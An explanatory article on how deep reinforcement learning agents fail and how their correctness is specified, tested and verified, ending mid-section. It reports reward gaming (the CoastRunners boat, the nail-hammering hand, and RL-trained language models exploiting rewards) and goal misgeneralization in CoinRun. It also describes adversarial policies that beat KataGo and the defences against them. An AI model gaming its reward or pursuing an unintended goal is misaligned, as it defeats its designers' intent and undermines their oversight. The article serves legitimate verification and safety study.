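# Doubts about the correctness of deep reinforcement learning agents, and how they are checked

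## How these agents are trained, and what it means for one to be correct

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, from its environment, which is whatever it acts on. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. "Deep" refers to the deep neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which stores what the agent has learned. Researchers have used the method to beat the best human players at Go, steer balloons in the stratosphere and save energy in cooling data centres. The resulting agents mostly do what their designers intended, but occasionally they do not. Nobody can find the mistake by reading the agent's code, because the learned behaviour is stored in the network's numbers.

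A small wheeled robot is a good example because its controller is easy to describe. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained controllers for the Turtlebot 3, a cheap research robot that had to reach a target without a map. Seven laser sensors, spaced 30 degrees apart across the front half-circle, measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, up to one metre. The controller takes these seven distances, plus the direction and distance of the target, and picks one of three actions: move forward, turn left 30 degrees on the spot, or turn right by the same amount.

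### The decision process, the return and the policy

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) write it as ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩ in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. S is the set of states. For the robot, a state includes its position, the direction it faces, and the positions of the obstacles and the target. A is the set of actions. P gives the probability that taking an action in one state leads to a particular next state. If the robot's wheels sometimes slip, for example, a move forward has several possible results. R is the reward for taking an action in a state, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

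The robot never observes its full state. It gets nine numbers, and two different spots in a room can produce the same nine. When they do, a controller without memory has to respond to both in the same way.

An episode is one complete run, from a starting situation until the robot arrives, collides or runs out of time. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards in it:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

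With γ = 0.99, for instance, a reward that comes 100 steps later counts for about 0.37 of its face value.

The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and here it is a neural network. Amir and colleagues used a tiny one with nine inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units each, and three outputs, one per action. Each hidden or output unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it and adds a constant offset. The hidden units then replace negative results with zero. The weights and offsets add up to 483 adjustable numbers. Even in a network this small, a person cannot tell from those numbers when the robot will turn left.

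Training usually starts from random values. The agent runs many episodes, and an algorithm adjusts these values to raise the expected return, which is the return averaged over everything left to chance. Amir and colleagues tried three algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the return that will follow each action, and the robot takes the action with the highest estimate. Reinforce directly makes actions that went with high reward more likely. PPO adds a second network that estimates how good each situation is, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. In all three, the network is trained toward the designer's purpose only through the reward.

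### What the designer wants, what the reward pays for, what the policy does

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish between the task a designer has in mind, the objective the designer writes down as a stand-in for it, and the finished system's behaviour in use. Their example is a robot that should carry a mug across a room quickly without breaking anything. The written objective might reward keeping a distance from other objects and penalise slowness or a wrong final position. This objective already simplifies the task, and the robot's behaviour may differ from what the objective specifies.

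The Turtlebot's reward can favour behaviour its designer does not want. At each step the robot earns three times the distance it has gained on the target, minus 0.001. Arrival adds 1 and a collision subtracts 1. This example assumes that the formula measures distance in metres, that rewards are not discounted, and that the robot starts two metres from the target. If the robot drives 1.5 metres towards the target and hits a table leg, it collects 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, less a few thousandths for the steps. If it turns on the spot for 500 steps and touches nothing, it collects −0.5. A designer who cares most about avoiding damage would prefer the run spent turning, but the crash scores about four points more. Arriving safely scores more than either, at about 7, so training still pushes the robot towards the target.

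*ROVER* (2025), a paper on checking robot policies, rewards much the same behaviour with a different formula. The robot is the same make and receives 24 distance readings. It earns reward for pointing towards the goal, loses some for being near obstacles, and gets a large bonus or penalty at the end.

An agent may collect reward through a loophole, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call specification gaming. It can also behave wrongly when the reward is right. DeepMind (2022) described cases of this, known as goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal nobody intended.

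### Correctness relative to a specification

For ordinary software, one can ask whether a program computes the mathematical function it is supposed to. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, explain that this question does not carry over to neural networks, because people use a network when they cannot write the function down, and so have nothing complete to compare the network with. People can still write down particular properties they want the network to have.

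Correctness is therefore relative to a specification, a written requirement used to judge behaviour. A robot that only turns on the spot satisfies "never hit anything" but fails "eventually reach the target". Landers and Doryab use the standard names for these two kinds of requirement, safety (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement, because "reach the target within 500 steps" has been violated if the robot hasn't arrived by step 500.

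The narrowest kind of specification concerns a single decision. It names a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, and the policy network f is correct if

f(x) ∉ Y for every x in X.

The robot's policy must not choose "forward" when the front sensor reports an obstacle so close that moving forward would hit it, the other sensors report room to turn away, and the target is still some distance off. X is the set of inputs that meet these conditions, and Y is the set of outputs in which "forward" scores highest. X is infinite because the distances vary continuously, so no list of test cases can cover all of it.

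A whole-run specification covers the closed loop, that is, the policy and its environment together, each action changing what the policy observes next. With X₀ for the set of permitted starting states and B for the set of bad states, it requires that

sₜ ∉ B at every time t, in every run that starts in X₀.

In a certain room with fixed furniture, the robot must never touch anything when it starts anywhere at least half a metre from the nearest obstacle. Checking this requires a description of the room and of how the robot moves, neither of which is needed to check the single-decision specification.

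Neither of these guarantees the other. Half a metre from the robot, neighbouring laser beams are about 26 centimetres apart, so a chair leg can fit between them. A policy that never drives into an obstacle its front sensor detects may still hit the chair. Conversely, a policy may choose to move forward on a forbidden combination of readings that never occurs in this room. Amir and colleagues still count this as a violation, reasoning that a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles. That standard is sensible for a robot that might go anywhere, but stricter than necessary for one that will only work in a single warehouse.

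The remaining form tolerates some failures and limits how many. It fixes a distribution D of starting situations and a limit p:

Pr(the episode fails, with its start drawn from D) ≤ p.

The robot meets its requirement if at most one episode in 1,000 ends in a collision when the start and target are chosen at random, with every spot on the room's free floor equally likely. The requirement has to include D as well as p, because the same robot could pass with starts spread over an open hall and fail with starts in a narrow corridor. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews ways to look for failures and estimate their probability in a black-box system, which the tester can run and watch but whose inner workings the tester cannot examine.

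The Turtlebot results show how far these standards can diverge. Amir and colleagues kept only the 780 policies that had reached the target in at least 96% of attempts during training. They checked each one against three single-decision specifications, for an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left and slightly to the right, and 752 policies violated at least one. A policy can violate a specification and still succeed in most attempts, because the success rate is an average over the situations that training happened to produce, while a single-decision specification covers every reading in its set, including readings that hardly ever occur.

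### What "some of the time" can mean

Suppose someone reports that a robot of this kind fails 2% of the time. Let p(θ, s) be the probability that the policy with network parameters θ fails when it starts in situation s. The 2% could arise in at least three quite different ways.

If the failure probability p(θ, s) is 0.02 for every policy and every start, then chance determines which episodes fail, even when the policy and start are the same. Trying again after a failure will usually work. The chance can come from the policy, if it draws its actions at random from a probability distribution, or from the environment, through a slipping wheel or a faulty sensor reading.

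Alternatively, p(θ, s) may be 1 for 2% of the starting situations and 0 for the rest. Trying again from the same situation then doesn't help. Amir and colleagues used deterministic policies, which always choose the same action for the same readings. They show a simulated robot that kept turning right and then left, because each pair of turns brought back the same readings. When they placed an obstacle 30 degrees to its left, the readings changed and the robot drove to the target.

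The variation may also lie between training runs. A random seed is the number that initializes a computer's random number generator, which determines the network's initial values and the chance events of training. Two runs with the same code and reward but different seeds produce different policies. If one policy in fifty fails from every start and the other forty-nine never fail, the average failure rate is again 2%, but a robot running any one of these policies will either always fail or never fail. The remedy is to test each policy and discard the one that fails.

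Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, separate variation across training runs from variation across repeated runs of one fixed policy. For each, they measure the spread of the results (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) and the risk (the average of the worst results, such as the worst five runs in a hundred). In their experiments, the algorithm with the best median performance was not always the most reliable one. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), a study of agents that defend computer networks, still uses the same division. This division has no separate category for differences between starting situations, since Chan and colleagues' only other category is variation over time within a training run. Unless the tester holds the starting situation fixed, the variation across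 repeated runs of one policy combines chance with differences between starts.

A specification that limits the failure probability concerns one trained policy, so it averages over starts and chance with θ held fixed. A figure averaged over seeds describes the training method, and it can mislead about the robot on the floor. Among the Turtlebot policies, 24 of the 260 trained with PPO passed all three collision checks, against 4 of the 260 trained with Reinforce and none of those trained with DDQN. PPO was plainly the better bet, and a PPO policy picked at random would still most likely have failed. (The 260 came from 52 seeds, with five policies saved at different stages of each run, so length of training accounts for some of the differences too.)

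### Testing, verification and validation

Testing means running the agent on chosen or random cases and comparing what happens with the specification. Neural network researchers use "verification" to mean proving that a property holds for every input in a set, or finding a counterexample, a specific input or run that violates the property. Validation means checking that the requirements, and the system built to meet them, suit the intended use. Standards bodies use "verification" more loosely. The *verification* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers any objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements, which would include test results. NIST's *validation* entry ties the requirements to a specific intended use.

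In the Turtlebot study, a question of validation remained after verification was complete. Amir and colleagues found that only two of the 780 policies met all six specifications, three against collisions and three against endless turning. One of the two needed twice as much clear space ahead as the other before it would move forward. The larger margin might suit a hospital corridor, but it could keep the robot from ever reaching a target close to a wall.

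## Why practitioners doubt that a trained agent always does what it was built to do

Practitioners have five reasons to doubt that a trained agent always does what it was built to do. First, designers express their purpose only through the reward. Second, nobody can read the trained network. Third, the usual score is an average. Fourth, retraining with a different random seed produces a different policy. Fifth, the agent's own actions determine which situations it encounters, including some that training hardly covered. There are counterarguments to each of these reasons, and some are good.

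### The reward carries the whole intention

In a conventional robot controller, a programmer can write a rule that the robot must not drive forward when the front sensor reads less than 20 centimetres, and a colleague can find that line and check it. The Turtlebot's training code instead has a line that subtracts 1 from the score for a collision, and the training algorithm finds some behaviour that scores well.

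In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, an essay he wrote while at Google Brain, Irpan (2018) retells a secondhand story from another researcher's talk. The researcher wanted a simulated robot hand to hammer in a nail and rewarded it for how far the nail went in. The hand punched the nail in without the hammer. After the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. The story illustrates the difficulty of correcting a reward, because each correction covered only the omission the researcher had just noticed.

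The people who commission an agent may not know what to ask for. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that system owners often have no clear idea of what they want to optimise, and that training an agent on one measure reveals others that matter. Specialists also find it hard to design rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes an experiment in which 11 practitioners chose between reward functions on someone else's behalf, using a small test world where earlier researchers had seen practitioners struggle with reward design.

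A well-designed reward can also fail to reach the agent. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) lists faults that developers have found in widely used training software. RLlib gave some agents a reward of 0 instead of the one the environment issued. Tianshou 0.4.2 dropped the rewards an agent earned while its opponent was moving. Neither fault produced an error message.

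In some tasks, this worry nearly disappears. In a two-player game, a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss captures the whole objective, which is part of why Go suited deep reinforcement learning. People also write the reward function, and it is short, so they can review it in a way they cannot review the network. But this review shows only what training rewarded, and does not rule out goal misgeneralization.

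### Nobody can read the network

Programmers can see what changed in ordinary software by comparing the old and new versions line by line. Gou and Lu's experiments show that comparing a neural network's weights is less informative, because a difference reveals that something changed but not whether the agent became worse. They trained agents with PPO on four simulated control tasks and deliberately corrupted the data passing between the environment and the training program, in some runs by altering a single value. In 888 of 900 such runs, the final weights differed from those of the clean run with the same seed. Yet most of the affected policies performed normally. Of the 728 runs that had passed two checks on their learning curves, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below clean ones.

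Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote that the people who own and operate real systems "need to be reassured about the controllers' intentions", especially when an agent finds an unexpected way of doing the job. After an error, owners also want to know where it came from, but an engineer can't reassure them or trace the error from a list of weights.

One remedy, described by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, is to search for a short program, in a specially designed language, whose behaviour matches the network's. People can read the program and software can verify it. These checks apply only to the program, so it has to run in place of the network, and it may perform worse.

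People can check a network without understanding its weights. For example, a verifier can prove that the network never picks a forbidden action within a given set of inputs. Because people can't gain confidence in an unreadable network by inspecting it, they have to rely on other methods like this one.

### An average can favour the policy that crashes

Many research papers judge an agent by its average return. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that a factory algorithm has to work on every robot and a recommender system for every user, and that an average can look fine even when some robots or users get poor results.

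Average return can hide failures, and it can even favour a policy that fails more often. In the two-metre Turtlebot drive described earlier, a safe arrival earns about 7, a crash half a metre short of the target earns about 3.5, and each step subtracts 0.001. If policy A never crashes, and policy B cuts corners, B might crash once in 1,000 episodes but take four fewer steps than A in all the others. The crashes would lower B's average return by 3.5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0035, and the saved steps would raise it by about 0.004, so B would have the higher average return.

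The designer could raise the collision penalty from 1 to 100. One crash in 1,000 episodes would then lower the average score by about 0.1, as much as 100 steps do, and A would easily score higher. But the larger penalty makes the start of training harder. While most of the robot's drives still end in a crash, turning on the spot scores far better than trying to reach the target, and the policy may settle on that behavior.

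Evaluators can also measure more than the average return. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend counting violations of each safety constraint separately and examining the worst few percent of returns. These checks can reveal failures that are common enough to occur during evaluation, but they do little to detect ones as rare as that of the simulated humanoid, which failed once in 110,000 episodes.

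### The same algorithm gives different policies

The best-known early evidence on random seeds comes from Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They used TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, to train HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that can only move forwards or backwards. They ran the same code with the same settings ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves looked like results from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016 for the difference. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the result shows how much two such groups can differ, not how often they differ that much. It was still troubling because many papers at the time claimed an improvement based on five runs or fewer.

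Results also varied with the code used. With the same network size, three published implementations of TRPO reached average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, asked how much the small number of runs had distorted published comparisons. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on every game in a benchmark of 26 Atari games, for which most papers had reported three or five runs. They then repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported. The medians varied so much that an algorithm called DER, which looked worse than another called OTR in the published figures, may be better. They concluded that settling such comparisons by the median takes roughly 50 to 100 runs, and few research groups can do that many.

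Their partial remedy was the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It gives a steadier comparison from fewer runs. It is a poor choice for someone worried about failures, because a quarter of all training runs could fail completely without affecting it.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, kept the worst runs in their averages and asked when a confidence interval, the usual statement of uncertainty, can be trusted. They ran eight algorithms on 14 simple environments, about 334,000 times for each algorithm and environment pair, and treated the results as the true values. They then drew 1,000 small datasets of each size and checked how often the 95% intervals computed from them missed those values. The intervals became reliable at 10, 50 or 100 seeds per pair, depending on how the environments and baselines were weighted.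 Those that were valid at 10 seeds were too wide to distinguish the algorithms. Jordan and colleagues advise using at least 100 seeds, and note that highly cited papers have used one, three or five.

Newer algorithms have reduced the variation but not removed it. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC, another common algorithm, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. PPO failed in 30% of its runs on one task, which was to swing a pendulum upright. In 2018, three of Irpan's ten runs had failed on a similar pendulum task with a different algorithm, and he remarked that a 30% failure rate counts as working.

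To compare algorithms, Tanaka and Mahmood measured the gap between runs at the 5th and 95th percentiles, as a share of the range of possible scores. Over 21 tasks on which every algorithm learned something, the gap averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it. In their experiments with supervised learning, where a network learns from fixed examples with known answers, the gap never exceeded 5%. The agents' scores were averaged over the whole of training, including the period when they were still learning. When only the last 100,000 steps were counted, PPO's gap was slightly wider and TD-MPC's slightly narrower.

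*Why2Speak* (2026) trained agents on two rewards, with three seeds each. For one reward, the measured effect was positive under two seeds and negative under the third. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the rewards, so a single run of each would have shown very little.

Some kinds of reinforcement learning are more stable than this. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) examines agents that learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded data. The average variance between seeds ranged from 0.0025 to 0.0043 across the four environments, a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 percentage points in the success rate. This fits Irpan's guess that seeds matter so much because an agent usually collects its own data. A run that happens to find good behaviour early then has better data to learn from, and one that doesn't may never recover. With recorded data, all runs learn from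 the same experience.

### Why the seed matters to someone with only one agent

An owner with a single policy might see this as a problem for researchers, because the owner can test that policy and discard it if it fails.

That remedy works less well when agents are judged by their return. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that runs with similar returns can still behave differently and fail in different ways. Also, if engineers correct a fault by changing the reward and retraining, they get a new policy. The old test results do not apply to it, and an apparent improvement may come from the seed rather than the new reward.

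Hussing and colleagues try to make separate runs agree. In the kind of algorithm they study, the policy picks action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(Q(s, a) / α),

where Q is the network's estimate of the return that will follow and α, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. At a high temperature all actions are almost equally likely. Suppose two runs have arrived at different estimates, Q₁ and Q₂. Hussing and colleagues prove that if both use a temperature of at least

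α(s) = maxₐ |Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a)| / κ,

then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most 2κ. The reason is fairly simple. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of an action has two parts. One is the difference between the two estimates for that action, divided by α, which the choice of temperature keeps below κ. The other comes from the sums that make each set of probabilities add up to 1, and the same bound applies to it.

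A single run has no access to another run's estimates, so their practical method, QED, trains two estimators inside each run and uses the disagreement between them instead. On 18 control tasks, QED reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude and roughly halved the variance in return, though it also slowed learning somewhat. It is the best answer so far to the concern that results depend on the random seed, but runs that agree can all make the same mistake. As Hussing and colleagues point out, an algorithm that always produced the same constant policy would be perfectly consistent.

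### The agent's actions choose its situations

Marzari and colleagues stress that a policy shapes the distribution of states it will encounter. An image classifier's labels, by contrast, don't affect which image it receives next. If the Turtlebot has learned to keep to the middle of corridors, it has had little practice close to walls. When a wheel slips and leaves it beside a wall at an odd angle, its sensors return a combination of readings that was rare in training, and training has not pushed the network towards a sensible action there. A poor action may then take the robot into an even less familiar state, so that errors build up over a run.

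The same loop operates during training. Irpan describes a HalfCheetah that learned to travel on its back, and guesses how this happened. Falling forward earned more than standing still, so the policy began to fall forward consistently. Then a big push turned the fall into a flip, which earned slightly more. From there, wriggling along upside down was easier to learn than getting up and running. By then, the policy was producing almost no experience of running upright to learn from.

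An opponent can also put an agent in situations it did not meet in training. In one experiment that Irpan recounts, researchers trained pairs of agents to play laser tag, using five random seeds. Agents from the same training run moved towards each other and fired. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, this behaviour broke down, although the runs differed only in their seed.

Reinforcement learning does have an advantage here over simply copying a human expert. The agent trains on the consequences of its own actions, so it gets practice at recovering from its ordinary mistakes, which a copy of a careful driver might never see. Designers can widen that practice by varying friction, weights or sensor noise from episode to episode. They can also train for the worst case over a set 𝒫 of possible environments, which means choosing the policy π that maximises

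J(π) = min over p in 𝒫 of (expected return of π in environment p).

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that policies trained this way tend to be too cautious. Both methods prepare the agent only for the variations that somebody thought to include.

### What developers report

Most recently, Gou and Lu checked their own work. Their evidence for the connection between environment and training program had been that the policy still learned, so they tested how good that evidence was. When they corrupted only some of the values, requiring a minimum improvement in return caught at most 10% of faulty runs, and comparing runs with ten clean seeds caught at most 21%. The variation between seeds explains much of this. On HalfCheetah, altering one value shifted the final return by a median of 85, while the standard deviation between clean seeds was 146. In the most extreme case, when they set every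 reward to zero, the pendulum's training log showed a return of 0, the best possible score on that task, for policies that really scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

Keeping a record on each side of the connection and comparing the two step by step did work. This method caught every fault injected between the two sides, on all three tasks where it was tried. It cannot detect a fault inside the environment itself or show whether the reward was a good idea.

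*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book on training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another case, an evaluation on 36 samples ranked the candidates differently from one on 500.

Older studies collected many such experiences. *muPRL* (2024) built a catalogue of real faults in reinforcement learning programs from 1,120 issues, code changes and commits on GitHub, together with questions from programmers' forums. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) did the same with 761 forum posts and issue reports. In *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development* (2023), Morovati, Tambon and colleagues sorted 927 Stack Overflow questions into 21 kinds of difficulty and asked 65 developers which they had met. At least 45% of the developers had experienced 18 of the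 21. The most common difficulties were understanding the method, using the software libraries and designing the program.

These studies are weaker evidence about finished agents than their numbers make them appear. People post on forums when they are stuck, and the 65 developers were self-selected from a list of 2,531 addresses. Most of the difficulties concern getting an agent to learn at all, and people are unlikely to mistake an agent that learns nothing for one that works. Faults are more troubling when the agent still appears to work. Irpan explains why developers have trouble identifying the cause of a failure. He expected to reproduce a published algorithm in two or three weeks but took six because of programming errors. When his agent did no better than chance, he could not tell whether the cause was an error in the code, a badly chosen setting or an unlucky seed.

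### Software and people fail too

Hand-written software is often unreliable too. One of the faults Gou and Lu found was in Gymnasium, a standard library of training environments. In one mode, version 1.3 left the first reward out of the recorded total for nearly every episode. People had written that code and anyone could read it, yet the fault was still released. But once someone finds a mistake in readable code, a programmer can correct the faulty lines and leave the rest alone, as Gymnasium's developers did in version 1.4. Repairing an agent usually means training it more, which can change its behaviour in any situation.

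People are a closer comparison. Employers cannot read a driver's brain, so they rely on tests, references and supervision, which shows that trusting something unreadable can be reasonable. The comparison is weaker for a fleet, because robots running the same policy share its flaws, while drivers make different mistakes.

Learned controllers have also earned some trust by working in practice. In 2018 Irpan could name only two production uses of deep reinforcement learning, both at Google, one of them to save power in data centres. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) lists an agent trained entirely in simulation as one of the field's practical successes. Its developers trained it against opponents with varied habits, then deployed it as a fixed controller that did no further learning. A fixed policy is easier to judge because the policy that runs is the one that was tested. A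 good record in use is evidence that an agent works, but only for the conditions in which it has been used.

Some owners plan to extend trust in stages. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) proposes a scheme for small satellites in which the agent first recommends actions and operators approve each one. Later they approve actions in groups, and eventually they let the agent act alone on the kinds of decision they have come to trust it with. The project had not yet put these stages into practice.

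That is a sensible response, because the doubt does not imply that the agent is wrong. A Turtlebot policy that will never break its specification also learned from reward, and its weights are just as unreadable. Its average return does not show how it behaves in rare cases, another seed would have produced a different policy, and its own actions still affect which situations it encounters. Since all five facts are true even of a flawless agent, they cannot show that a particular agent has a flaw, only that its correctness is unproved. Showing that an agent is wrong takes a counterexample, like those Amir and colleagues found for most of their Turtlebot policies.

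## What kinds of failure there are, and how to tell which has occurred

A counterexample shows that an agent broke its specification but not why, and the right repair depends on the cause. Rewriting the reward won't help if the reward was already correct, nor will more training if no policy could have avoided the failure.

Engineers need to distinguish at least five causes of failure. The reward may favour behaviour the designer didn't want. The agent may have learned the wrong goal even though the reward was right. It may have learned the right goal but fail to pursue it competently in an unusual situation. The training code or the simulator may contain a bug. Or it may be that no policy could have avoided the failure. These causes can combine. For instance, a bug that corrupts the reward can produce an agent that looks just like one with a badly designed reward.

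Most programmers use "bug" for a mistake in code, but researchers who test policies use it for a failure that a better policy would have avoided in the same situation. In that sense, an agent can have bugs even if its training code is correct, and a failure that no policy could have avoided is not a bug.

### A reward that favours the wrong behaviour

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, which involves the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms.

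The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timing its movement to hit each target just as it reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat can earn by completing the course normally.

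This agent was excellent as judged by its reward, so further training could only have made it better at circling. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate episodes, or working out a sensible reward from many similar games. It also noted a weakness in the last idea: if driving off the road is penalized only lightly in most racing games, an agent might wrongly treat it as minor in a setting where it matters a great deal. Language models trained by reinforcement learning also exploit their rewards.

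### A wrong goal learned from a right reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent that receives the right reward but learns to pursue something else. One of the tasks was CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. A program generates the levels, so the agent has to learn to deal with obstacles in general rather than memorise a few routes.

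During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, it was at a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, handling obstacles as well as before. The result was the same across ten random seeds. In training, going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

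Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels, up to 20%. With a randomly placed coin in just 2% of levels, the agents missed the coin far less often in testing, and larger shares helped further. The researchers also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident. Even agents that had never trained with a randomly placed coin reached it more often than that, so the coin had some influence on them.

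A little variety in training does not always help as much. In a maze game, the researchers trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

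The wrong goal can also be a step towards the right one. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless and collecting them wasted time.

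Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire skills that work in new situations, and some other goal must correlate with the intended one in training but diverge from it later. Both conditions are common outside video games. They don't guarantee that the agent will learn the wrong goal, and the experiments cannot show how often it does in practical applications.

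### Competence that disappears in unusual situations

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of the opponent's stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and had learned by playing against itself. They kept KataGo's network fixed and trained the adversary on games against it, beginning with early, weaker versions of KataGo. The adversary's training program could run KataGo's network on any position to get its evaluation, but had no access to the network's weights.

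The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and the adversary was then ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and repeated the training.

The new adversary exploits a different weakness. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, and then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't, and the adversary captures it. This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games in which KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move. A visit is one step in exploring possible continuations, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human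 players at this setting. At ten million visits per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but people can copy its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The researcher also won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, an enormous advantage.

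This failure differs from the one in CoinRun because KataGo's moves were still aimed at winning. Its reward was also right, but its evaluation of these positions was badly wrong. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at every turn, and in the games it lost, that estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

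### How later defences of KataGo fared

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the newer networks, it won 47% of 400 games, still using a form of the cyclic attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own continued and expanded training on such positions. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a kind of network that relates distant parts of the board to each other directly. At the time, KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board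 from small neighbourhoods, and some people suspected that this made large rings hard to recognise.

The table shows how often newly trained or retrained adversaries won. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by FAR.AI, the institute that ran it.

| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, network of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
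| The same, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, network of December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the defended versions of KataGo did well against the attacks they had trained on, and the defences made new attacks harder to find. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary against the network from the nine-round defence. It won 81% of games when the network used 512 search visits per move, but only 4% at 4,096. But each defence covered particular versions of the attack. Human players find the variants much alike and equally easy to answer, but what the network learned from one did not reliably help it against the next. An adversary also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and so lost a large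 area.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported a more encouraging result for a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games of the cyclic adversary, the probability that an attack would succeed fell from 70% to 24%. However, that comparison used old attacks, and Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that the new network should be tested against a new adversary trained to beat it.

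All these figures describe networks from 2024 or earlier. According to KataGo's training site, the program gained official support for transformers in July 2026, and the first transformer networks joined its training run in August. Tseng and colleagues' own transformer was vulnerable, so switching to transformers is not by itself a reason to think the weakness is gone.

### Faults in the training code or the simulator

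A programming fault in the training software can stay hidden because the software still produces an agent, and nobody knows exactly which agent it should have produced. Zhang and colleagues give the example of balancing a pendulum upright. One controller takes 10 seconds on average and overshoots by up to 15 degrees, while another takes 15 seconds and overshoots by up to 5. A tester cannot tell from either result whether the training code was correct.

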